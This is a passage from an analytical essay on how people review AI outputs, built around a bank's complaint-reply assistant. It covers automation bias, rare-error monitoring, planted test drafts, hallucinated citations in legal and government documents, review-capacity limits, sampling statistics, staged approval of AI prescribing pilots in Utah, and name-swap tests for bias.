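A category is the kind of bounded output that Relins and Birks consider workable to oversee. But the radiologists looked at the same image as the supposed AI and answered the same question, so they had no extra context to add. The loan officer is better placed because of what she knows about the applicant, but she would lose that advantage if she saw only the data used for the score. Having information the system lacks therefore seems to matter more than whether the output is a number or a letter. Fluent prose may make automation bias worse, as Relins and Birks expect, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

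*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of physicians who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against rare mistakes, because a physician could accept one wrong suggestion in fifty without the notes as a whole looking any different.

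### When errors are rare

Between 22% and 50% of the material was wrong in the experiments with faulty drafts, recommendations and mammogram categories, compared with only 2% of the bank's drafts. Breeden argues that human review fails when errors are this rare, because reviewers become desensitised, rarely spot the unexpected failure and start to rely on the automated answer. He proposes instead that a language model check messages first and send the doubtful ones to a person.

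The bank's screening follows roughly this plan, and it changes how often reviewers see errors. A handler who reads 40 unscreened drafts a day sees, on average, four wrong ones in a five-day week. In the flagged queue, one draft in four is wrong, so she has good reason to stay alert. Among the drafts that passed, only one in 234 is wrong, so at the same pace she would see one about every six working days. It is probably unrealistic to ask her to read the passed drafts as carefully as the flagged ones.

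Breeden also notes that better systems make monitoring harder because failures become less common. If a new version of the assistant got only 0.2% of drafts wrong, a tenth of the present rate, the same checks would flag 16 wrong drafts and 499 good ones, so only one flag in 32 would be correct. Customers would be much better off, but a handler who has dismissed 31 false alarms will expect the next one to be false too. The bank should lower the false alarm rate before blaming her for missing the real one.

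### Judging first, linked sources and warnings

A natural remedy is to have the reviewer reach her own conclusion before she sees the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Some saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. Those who saw the AI's first scored 85% overall and the others 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's first scored 8.9 points higher.

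That result is weak evidence against judging first, because the researchers planted no errors. The AI alone scored 87% and physicians without it scored 75%, so following its advice was usually sensible. Reviewers who judge first give up some of the benefit of good advice in the hope of resisting bad advice, and this trial could measure only the lost benefit.

Everett and colleagues found that the AI was more likely to repeat physicians' diagnoses when the physicians went first and it received their answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases examined afterwards, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had. A second opinion is worth little if it repeats the first, so if the bank asks handlers to note the right outcome before opening a draft, it should keep those notes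 from the assistant until the draft is finished.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people resist bad advice. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions unaided. For each question, they then saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

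All the physicians had committed to an answer beforehand, yet they kept it in only 31 (65%) of the 48 decisions where they were right and the AI was wrong. They resisted the AI's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the linked sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did.

Those are small numbers, and nobody assigned the sources at random. Wrong answers that are nearly right may come with better-looking sources and also be more convincing in themselves, so the sources may not have caused the whole gap. No group saw the answers without sources, either. Even so, the result fits the bank's late-fee draft well. A link beside the sentence about the $35 fee would lead to the clause that sets the fee, which fully supports the sentence. The refund rule is in a different document, and nothing in the draft calls for a link to it. For this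 kind of error, the bank would do better to show the handler every policy that applies to the complaint, whether or not the draft mentions it.

Explanations also have a poor record. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation did not remove the harm.

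Warnings about particular outputs look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to diagnose six cases with or without such a warning. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate and clinically serious errors. The warning showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw it scored 7.6 points higher, although the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

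The bank's flags are a cruder version of this remedy, and this trial supports showing handlers which line of the scoring guide a draft failed. Every treated physician got both the traffic light and the general reminder, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from each. Errors that researchers write on purpose may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that models share. If the assistant and the judges all misread the refund policy, the late-fee draft will get a green light, and the handler may trust it more than she would have without one.

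### Planted errors and enough time

Airport security officers sometimes see images of weapons that software has added to X-rays of ordinary bags. The bank could similarly mix faulty drafts into the queue. None of the trials above tested whether this keeps reviewers alert, but it would at least measure how many errors they catch. If handlers correct 35 of 50 planted drafts, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%.

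The planted drafts should resemble the assistant's real mistakes. A test of only wrong dates would overstate the handlers' accuracy, since a wrong date is one of the easiest errors to find. The software must also prevent a planted draft from reaching a customer if the handler approves it. The bank should tell its staff that it plants drafts, because a handler who discovers a secret test is likely to assume the next odd draft is also a test.

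The effect of review time is harder to judge from the evidence. The physicians in the 2025 trial had more than 12 minutes per case, and faulty recommendations still misled them, so time alone isn't enough. *AI Consilium* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took longer, so some of their gain may have come from the extra time. A bank can still check whether its own schedule allows careful review. If thinking through a complaint takes six minutes and the target for reviewing a flagged draft is two, the handlers can't be forming their own view of most cases, even if the procedure requires it.

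### How many wrong replies still go out

Of the 200 materially wrong drafts a month, the automated checks flag 160 and miss 40. Suppose that reviewers correct 70% of the 160, or 112. The other 48 go out, and so do the 40 that nobody flagged, if staff send those without finding the error. That makes 88 wrong replies. In general:

Wrong replies sent = wrong drafts × (1 − share flagged × share of flagged errors corrected)

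For the bank this is 200 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or 88.

| Share of flagged errors that reviewers correct | Flagged but sent anyway | Never flagged | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| 70% | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| 33%, as in the study by Biro and colleagues | 107 | 40 | 147 |

The last row is worse than the result without screening, when staff who read every draft and caught half of the errors would let 100 wrong replies through. Screening helps only if reviewers catch much more than half of the errors in flagged drafts, or if staff keep reading the drafts that passed. If staff still caught half of the 40 unflagged errors, the total in the middle row would drop from 88 to 68. But telling staff that a draft has passed every check gives them little encouragement to look for errors in it.

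Because the formula multiplies the two shares, improving the weaker one helps more. Raising the reviewers' share from 70% to 80% brings the total number of wrong replies to 72, while raising the checks' share from 80% to 90% brings it to 74. Reviewers can also introduce errors. They read 490 good drafts that the checks flagged by mistake, and if they spoil 2% of those, about ten more wrong replies go out. With the original shares, that brings the total to 98, almost the same as when the bank had no checks.

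### References that nobody looked up

Public failures of human review have mostly involved errors that were easy to find. The best-known are court filings with invented citations. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected 2,334 cases worldwide involving hallucinated material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026). *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the count at 712 eleven months earlier.

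The rate may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. But the recent counts may grow, because he seems to have kept finding older cases. The database now holds 944 cases from before 2026, up from 712 when that year began. Charlotin doesn't consider the problem major given how many cases courts handle. However, his database can include only errors that somebody noticed, and a misdescribed real case is harder to notice than an invented one.

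Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. They have no colleague to read the filing before it goes to court. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, which offers free tools for comparing citations with court records. Such tools would help these litigants more than a rule requiring human review.

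Deloitte Australia had plenty of reviewers, but a report it completed for the Australian government in July 2025 cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, in Fortune). The report was about the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The government department said the substance of the report stood.

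Deloitte gave its own account in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released. The team had used AI at the end, to shorten a summary of a court case it had already prepared and to complete and format the citations. All team members had received training that stressed checking outputs against source materials. They reviewed the AI's work and corrected some errors but not others. When a newspaper asked about four of the sources, Deloitte checked again and found further errors.

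The letter describes a risk assessment and the client's consent for a different use of AI, analyzing computer code. It mentions neither for the formatting, presumably because formatting seemed too trivial to need them. But the formatting tool could alter the text after the experts had finished with it. Reviewing its output could have taken little effort. The team had given the AI its complete list of sources, so software could have compared the finished citations with that list and flagged any title that wasn't on it.

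Even more people handled South Africa's draft national AI policy, which the Cabinet approved on 25 March and 1 April 2026 and the government published for comment on 10 April (Nozulela, 2026). The news outlet News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious, as ITWeb reported. At least 10% of the academic references were false, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April and formally cancelled it in June. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most likely explanation was unverified AI-generated citations.

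These failures probably happened because nobody had the specific job of checking the references. Relins and Birks's dilemma doesn't explain them, because a reviewer can find out whether a journal exists without redoing the policy analysis. At two minutes each, checking a list of 60 references would take two hours. A minister who approves a policy reasonably assumes that officials checked the references, while the officials may assume that whoever compiled the list did so. Adding another approver would not have helped unless someone had told that person to open the sources. The bank can avoid the same gap by having handlers confirm particular facts, such as whether the app was working on the due date, instead of clicking a button marked "approved".

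### What human review counts for in law and supervision

In the European Union, human review can determine whether a publisher must disclose that AI wrote a text. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, deployers who publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises in fighting crime are separately exempt. The rule does not cover a private reply to one customer, but it might cover a public guide to new banking regulations.

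The exemption makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to tidy a reporter's article. The newspaper shouldn't have to label the article as machine-written, and readers may gain more from a publisher they can hold responsible than from a label. But Article 50(4) itself sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. A European ministry that published something like the South African draft could have argued that officials had reviewed it and that the ministry was responsible for it. Readers would then not have been told that AI had helped to write the document, and would have had less reason to look up the references.

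Financial supervisors have started to doubt whether they should ask for a human in the loop. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms told the Bank of England in February 2026 that the approach was breaking down as their use of AI grew. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested in May that maintaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

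The experiments mostly support the officials. A complaint handler controls neither the assistant nor the time she gets per draft, so naming her as the safeguard blames someone who can't fix the process. An executive who answers for all 88 wrong replies can change the review targets, pay for better checks or withdraw the assistant. But accountability usually takes effect after the harm. Deloitte returned about a fifth of its fee, but only after the report had been public for weeks. Knowing which executive was responsible does little for a customer who missed the ombudsman's deadline because of a wrong letter, so the bank still needs a way to catch errors it can't undo before a letter goes out.

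## Deciding which outputs people review

Carefully reviewing the month's 10,000 drafts would take 1,333 hours, at eight minutes each. Suppose the team has the 2,000 hours it needed when it wrote every letter by hand, at twelve minutes each. The bank then has enough staff time to review every draft, but that changes if complaints grow faster than the team.

### When outputs outgrow the reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as an inequality:

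Number of outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewers' available time

When the review work exceeds the time reviewers have, either a backlog grows or reviewers spend less time on each item. If they spend less time, review becomes nominal because they keep approving items at the usual pace without examining them. Naito cites a study of patent examiners by Frakes and Wasserman, which found that after promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

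Suppose the workload grows by a share *g* each year, while reviewers' hours stay fixed at *s* times what the work initially requires. The reviewers fall behind after ln(*s*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. For the bank, *s* is 1.5, so with 30% growth the team falls behind in about a year and a half. Doubling the team would delay this by 2.6 years. Naito also proves that adding the same number of reviewers every year only postpones the date, because compound growth eventually overtakes linear growth.

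Naito concludes that hiring, training and better tools are weak remedies compared with slowing the growth in workload. That follows mathematically in the long run, but these remedies may help an institution that is already busy more than slower growth would. Halving the bank's growth rate to 15% would gain it about 1.4 years, roughly half of what doubling the team would gain. The long-run argument also has limited practical force, because no workload grows by 30% a year forever.

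The argument applies only where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, people are accountable for mistakes and anyone may submit. Naito's examples are patent offices, courts and peer review. The argument doesn't cover a hospital whose own staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital's caseload limits the number of outputs. The bank falls in between. It drafts one reply per complaint, but its customers can use AI too, and someone who would once have written one complaint may now send five. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

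### Limiting what comes in

Naito proposes limiting how much goes to review without judging the submissions themselves, because an AI judge would make errors and a human judge would use up the time the scheme is meant to save. The institution would cap its reviewers' hours and give each verified person an allowance of submissions. It would also score each submission by comparing features that software can count, such as the number of claims, pages and references in a patent application, with the median for past applications.

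Anyone who exceeds the allowance or the permitted score has to wait. In Naito's illustration, the submitter waits in an office that checks identity documents, for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. An application at eight times the threshold would require sixteen hours. Naito prefers waiting to fees because people differ far more in wealth than in hours, but offers this example only to show that a scheme could meet all the requirements, and doesn't recommend it.

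The cap guarantees that reviewers have enough time for each item they take up, but it does this by moving the overload into a queue, where everyone can at least see it. The case for the rest of the scheme comes from a simulation, in which the full scheme lasted longer than extra staffing alone in 91% of runs, by a median of three years. Nobody has tried the scheme, so Naito had to assume how much the score would cut the workload and for how long. If submitters learn to beat the score within about six years, the scheme outlasts extra staffing alone in fewer than half of the runs, and Naito thinks they might learn in one or two years.

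The allowance is the more reliable part, because in the simulation it never did worse than extra staffing alone, provided that running it took no money from reviewing. A bank could use an allowance internally, for instance by limiting how many AI-written reports each department sends to the directors, but it can't limit its customers' right to complain.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects AI to both write and review academic papers. Naito rightly objects that somebody must then verify the AI reviewer, but people can do this by checking a sample of its decisions, which takes far less time than repeating them all.

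### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company where code was produced faster than people could review it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked for twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The share of changes that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, did not rise.

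The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. It made up most of the difference with software:

| Share of code changes with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of code changes tripled, these shares understate the shift. About nine times as many code changes as before had no human reviewer. The number with a written human comment also rose by about two thirds, so reviewers were doing more work than before, but on a smaller share of the code.

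The flat revert rate is reassuring only about faults that developers noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to undo instead of patching. It doesn't count security holes that nobody has found, faults fixed by a later change, or code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. With fewer people reading the code, fewer can notice a fault.

He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But they couldn't see which files each change touched, so they treat this result as only suggestive. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop but that slower damage remains possible, which seems right. The bank could likewise miss slower damage if it judged its letters by how many customers wrote back to object.

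### How open-source projects ration review

Open-source software projects accept code from strangers, and many rely on volunteers to review it. A maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, said that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". A member of the steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted 19,000 lines of code generated with Claude Code. In response, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

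Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, found three approaches to AI-generated contributions in the written rules of 67 prominent projects and communities as of February 2026. Some projects ban these contributions, often because nobody can be sure where the code came from or what licence covers it. Others accept them if contributors disclose the use of AI and take responsibility for the result. A third group applies its existing quality standards to every contribution and adds few rules about AI. A few projects have stopped accepting any changes from outsiders. The study didn't measure whether any of these rules reduced reviewers' work.

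A ban on AI-generated code saves the most reviewing time if contributors obey it, but it also excludes good code, and contributors can hide their use of AI. A disclosure rule also depends on contributors' honesty, and even honest disclosure doesn't reduce how much reviewers have to read. Naito points out that there is no reliable way to tell afterwards whether AI wrote a text, so reviewers who can't verify disclosures have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated.

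Making contributors accountable is more promising because it can add reviewing time. Contributors who must answer for a change have a reason to check it before anyone else does, so the amount of checking grows with the number of contributors. The bank could apply the same rule to the monthly analysis of complaints. The employee who asked the assistant for the analysis would compare its figures with the complaints database and sign the result before sending it to a director.

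### Choosing what to read

The bank has several ways to choose which drafts its handlers read, and the choice matters more than how many hours they spend reading. Suppose handlers correct 70% of the wrong drafts they read, 500 of the 9,350 unflagged drafts deal with a deadline or a legal right, and ten of those 500 are wrong.

| What handlers read | Hours a month | Wrong replies still sent |
|---|---|---|
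| Every draft | 1,333 | 60 |
| 650 drafts at random | 87 | 191 |
| The 650 flagged drafts | 87 | 88 |
| The flagged drafts and 300 others at random | 127 | 87 |
| The flagged drafts, all 500 on deadlines and rights, and 300 others at random | 193 | 80 |

Reading every draft prevents the most errors, though probably fewer than 70% of them when only one draft in fifty is wrong. Full review makes sense for a new use, while volumes are small and nobody knows how the system fails. Reviewers correct errors fastest in the flagged drafts, where each correction takes about 46 minutes of reading, compared with about 45 hours in the unflagged drafts.

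Handlers review the 300 random drafts to estimate how many wrong drafts the automated checks miss, which they could not learn by reviewing only flagged drafts. This review prevents very few errors, so the bank should budget for it as a measurement rather than as a way to protect customers.

Reading all 500 drafts on deadlines and rights saves only seven customers from a wrong letter, but those customers could lose something the bank can't give back. A simple rule is to rank drafts by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. A draft with a 1% chance of costing a customer $2,000 has an expected cost of $20, so reviewers should read it before one with a 20% chance of costing someone $35, which has an expected cost of $7. The risk tier in the register is a rough version of this ranking for whole uses.

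Sampling grave cases more heavily raises the measured error rate, just as adding difficult cases did in the release test, but the bank can correct for it. Suppose handlers review all 500 grave drafts and find all ten errors, then review a random 300 of the other 8,850 drafts and find one. The measured rate is 11 errors in 800 drafts, or 1.4%. But the one error in the random sample represents about 30 among the 8,850, so the best estimate is 40 errors in all 9,350 drafts, or 0.4%.

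The flags are a form of routing by uncertainty, in which software passes doubtful cases to a person. Besides a judge's verdict, the software could use the assistant's stated confidence, or measure how much the assistant's answers differ when it answers the same letter five times. Utah uses a version of this in a pilot where an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the AI must pass a case to a physician if, for example, the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

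Routing fails when the system is wrong but its confidence is high. An assistant that gets the refund policy wrong will omit the refund from all five answers, and because the answers agree, it will appear certain. A customer's right to ask for a person doesn't help either if the letter gives her no reason to doubt it. Some of the random sample must therefore come from the drafts with the highest confidence.

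The bank also has to decide how to handle a rise in doubtful cases. If it keeps the threshold fixed, a bad month may produce 1,300 flags, and handlers will rush them. If it always gives handlers only the 650 most doubtful drafts, the other 650 go out unread, and nobody notices unless the bank also tracks how many drafts exceeded the threshold.

### What a random sample can show

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is about (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Among the 9,350 unflagged drafts, 40 are wrong, so *p* is 0.43%. A random sample of 300 drafts will miss all 40 about 28% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the bank needs to sample about 700.

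The same formula gives the highest plausible error rate when a sample contains no errors. Setting (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 checks without an error, the limit is 1%. One error raises the limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

These limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. If she notices only a share *d* of them, the limit after a clean sample becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*).

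| Share of errors the reviewer notices | Limit after 300 clean checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one of the 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 700 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 1,000 |
| 33% | 3.0% | 2,100 |

The share of errors that reviewers catch is uncertain. With only 50 planted errors, the bank's estimate ranged from 56% to 81%, and the share may be lower for unflagged drafts because errors are so rare in them. A second reader helps, as long as she doesn't know what the first one decided. Having two people read 300 drafts carefully is usually cheaper than having one person skim 2,100.

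The formula doesn't include the number of outputs, so 300 clean checks would still support a limit of 1% if the bank sent ten times as many letters. Verifying an automated reviewer therefore need not take more work as volume grows. This weakens Naito's objection to AI review, but only for an organisation that cares about the rate of errors. Naito argues that where errors are grave, the number of failures is what matters, and at a 1% error rate, sending ten times as many letters produces ten times as many wrong ones. The bank needs about 560 clean checks to show that no more than 50 of 9,350 letters are wrong, and 5,600 to show the same for 93,500 letters.

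The sample also has to be random. A supervisor who picks letters from the top of the pile will see mostly simple ones, because handlers finish those first. The bank also cannot add last spring's checks that found no errors to this month's if the assistant has changed in between.

### When the output is an action

A draft letter does nothing until someone sends it, but an action takes effect at once, so a later review can only limit the damage. Suppose the bank lets the assistant refund late fees of up to $50 and checks a random 10% of the refunds afterwards. On average, the number of wrong actions up to and including the first one that reviewers catch is:

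1 ÷ (share checked × share of errors that reviewers notice)

If reviewers check 10% of the refunds a bank's AI assistant issues and notice 70% of the errors in those they check, the assistant will have made about 14 errors, on average, by the time they catch one, however rare errors are. Fourteen wrong refunds cost the bank at most about $700, so checking afterwards is good enough. If the assistant could close accounts, 14 customers might be unable to pay their rent before anyone at the bank knew of the problem, so a person should approve that kind of action first.

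The bank can often make an action reversible instead. It could hold each closure for two days and tell the customer, which gives the customer and a reviewer time to stop it. Or it could withhold the permission altogether. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* prohibits the renewal system from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled or addictive substances, so physicians don't have to review those actions.

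A reviewer who sees actions one at a time may miss their combined effect. An assistant might change a customer's address, cancel her card and post a new one. Each step is routine, but if the request came from a thief, the third step sends the thief a working card. The bank should ask for approval before the card goes out and show the reviewer the recent change of address. Asking for approval of all three steps would triple the reviewer's work and probably teach her to click without reading. A limit of $50 per refund also needs a limit per customer, or the assistant could pay one customer $150 in three refunds.

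The reviewer should see the bank's own records of the account before and after the action, because the assistant's description of what it did is also generated text and may be wrong too.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that Utah authorised in October 2026 combines most of these methods. Nolla Health's AI issues initial acne prescriptions to adults, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians review its work in three stages, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of each. The last column below applies the rule of three, assuming that each patient receives one prescription and that physicians notice every error.

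| Stage | Physicians' review | Limit if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.75% |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | 3% after one month, if the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month |

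The first stage protects patients well, since two people have to miss an error before it reaches anyone, but it is a weak measurement. If each physician noticed only a third of errors, as in the experiment with drafted replies to patients, and their misses were independent, the two together would notice 56%, and the limit would rise from 3% to about 5%. In the second stage, where one physician reviews alone, the same detection rate would raise the limit from 0.75% to 2.25%.

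To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The agreement target is much looser than the limits in the table. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet it, yet the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. Not every disagreement is an error, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams. The target of no serious adverse events could miss rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 500 patients. The two stages may last as little as four and eight weeks, so harm that develops slowly could also appear after they end.

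In the third stage, about ten wrong prescriptions would go out, on average, for each one that falls into the 10% sample. Reviewing every reported side effect should uncover some errors sooner, but it won't uncover a prescription for a rash that isn't acne if the cream has no effect. The state has left responsibility with the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for twelve months, prohibits Nolla's terms of service from excluding liability for medical harm from the AI's outputs.

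Utah demanded more evidence in two pilots that only renew existing prescriptions. In one of them, Legion's AI must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion needs over 98% agreement on 250 requests that a physician reviews beforehand, then over 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review later. If physicians found no errors, those stages would support upper limits of 1.2% and 0.3% on the error rate. The difference in required evidence makes sense if a wrong acne treatment does little harm, and Nolla describes acne as low risk.

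In Doctronic's pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may renew drugs in that class on its own, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class keeps good results on common drugs from masking poor results on a rare one. Nolla's totals, as the company describes them, are not broken down by group. If 30 of its first 500 patients had very dark skin and physicians found no errors among them, the true error rate for that group could still be almost 10%.

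## Testing for unequal treatment in generated text

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of customers. If 2% of the assistant's drafts are materially wrong, the rate could be 1% for four fifths of customers and 6% for the rest.

### Comparing groups with the default score

Analysts can look for such differences in the default score by comparing rates. In an invented example, validators run the score on 2,000 past loans, 1,000 to each of two groups. The score would have approved 80% of group A and 70% of group B. This gap in selection rates doesn't by itself show that the score is unfair, because 5% of group A defaulted and 10% of group B did. The validators also compare errors. Among borrowers who repaid, the score would have refused 17% in group A and 25% in group B, so a reliable borrower in group B is more likely to be turned away.

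People disagree about which of these rates should be equal. When two groups default at different rates, an imperfect score can't equalise every measure of error at once, so the bank has to choose among them. It can compare the measures before choosing, then adjust the score, for instance by giving some past loans more weight in training.

Most of what this method needs is missing for the complaints assistant. The bank may not record a customer's ethnicity or first language. It often lacks this information for loans too, so analysts estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. The assistant also writes letters rather than making yes-or-no decisions. Two letters can both be accurate even though one apologises for "a serious failure on our part" and the other for "any inconvenience".

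Testing also needs to cover two kinds of harm. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, separates allocational harm, where one group gets less of something valuable, from representational harm, where the language used about a group is unfair. A missing refund is an allocational harm, while a letter that tells a customer with a foreign-sounding name what a due date is does representational harm. A case summary that plays down one customer's distress could do both if a manager uses it to decide who gets help.

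### The same complaint under two names

The usual solution is to create the groups artificially. The bank takes a past complaint, makes two copies that differ only in the customer's name, and has the assistant answer each in a separate request. Software can record whether each reply offers a refund and mentions the ombudsman, and a judge model that doesn't see the names can score the tone.

Suppose the bank does this with 1,000 difficult complaints from customers who are all entitled to a refund under its policy. For each pair of names, it draws the first from a list of those common in one ethnic group and the second from a list of those common in another.

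| | Second name offered a refund | Second name not offered one |
|---|---|---|
| **First name offered a refund** | 900 | 60 |
| **First name not offered one** | 30 | 10 |

The assistant offers a refund to 96% of the first names and 93% of the second, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 910 pairs with matching results contribute nothing to the gap. If names made no difference, the other 90 should split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

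McNemar statistic = (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of such tests, and a value of 10 or more in about two tests in 1,000. Some papers, including *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3 here. The true gap is probably between 1.1 and 4.9 points. If 500 customers with names like those on the second list send such complaints each month, about 15 of them miss a refund the assistant would have offered under a different name.

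The assistant's answers vary from run to run, and 30 pairs went the other way, so a reporter who tried a single pair could easily have found the opposite bias. The bank can measure this variation by also running pairs in which both names come from the same list. As in the release test, it should use 1,000 different complaints rather than 100 complaints with ten pairs of names each. It should also decide in advance which comparison matters most. If it compares refunds, tone and advice across seven groups, it will make at least 18 comparisons, and about one will probably look significant by chance.

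### What a change of name leaves out

Changing only the customer's name doesn't test whether the assistant misunderstands people who write in a dialect or a second language. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this limitation in their own study of names and cited Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users described as having limited English.

The bank can test for this by having someone rewrite each complaint in a dialect such as African American English and asking speakers of that dialect to confirm that the facts and the request are unchanged. The results are harder to interpret than when only the customer's name is changed, because rewriting a letter may also make it more or less clear. A customer who misses a refund is worse off whether the cause is the dialect or the clarity of the letter.

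If the bank finds a gap between names, it can remove the name before the letter reaches the model and have software add the greeting afterwards, but some demographic clues would remain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity after their names were removed.

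Paired tests also miss unequal effects that come from what people complain about. If the assistant responds poorly to complaints about international transfers, it will do so for both copies of such a letter, and the test will show no gap, even though most of the affected customers may be immigrants. To find this problem, the bank has to compare error rates by type of complaint and learn who sends each type.

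### OpenAI's test of names in ChatGPT

OpenAI ran an early large test of this kind on real conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) collected 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT subscribers had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. They sorted the requests into 66 tasks and had six OpenAI models answer them as if the users had different first names.

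GPT-4o then judged whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype. One request was for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education to a woman and engineering to a man might count as a stereotype, but it could also happen by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, much as the bank subtracts its 30 pairs from its 60.

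The net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of conversations. It was highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

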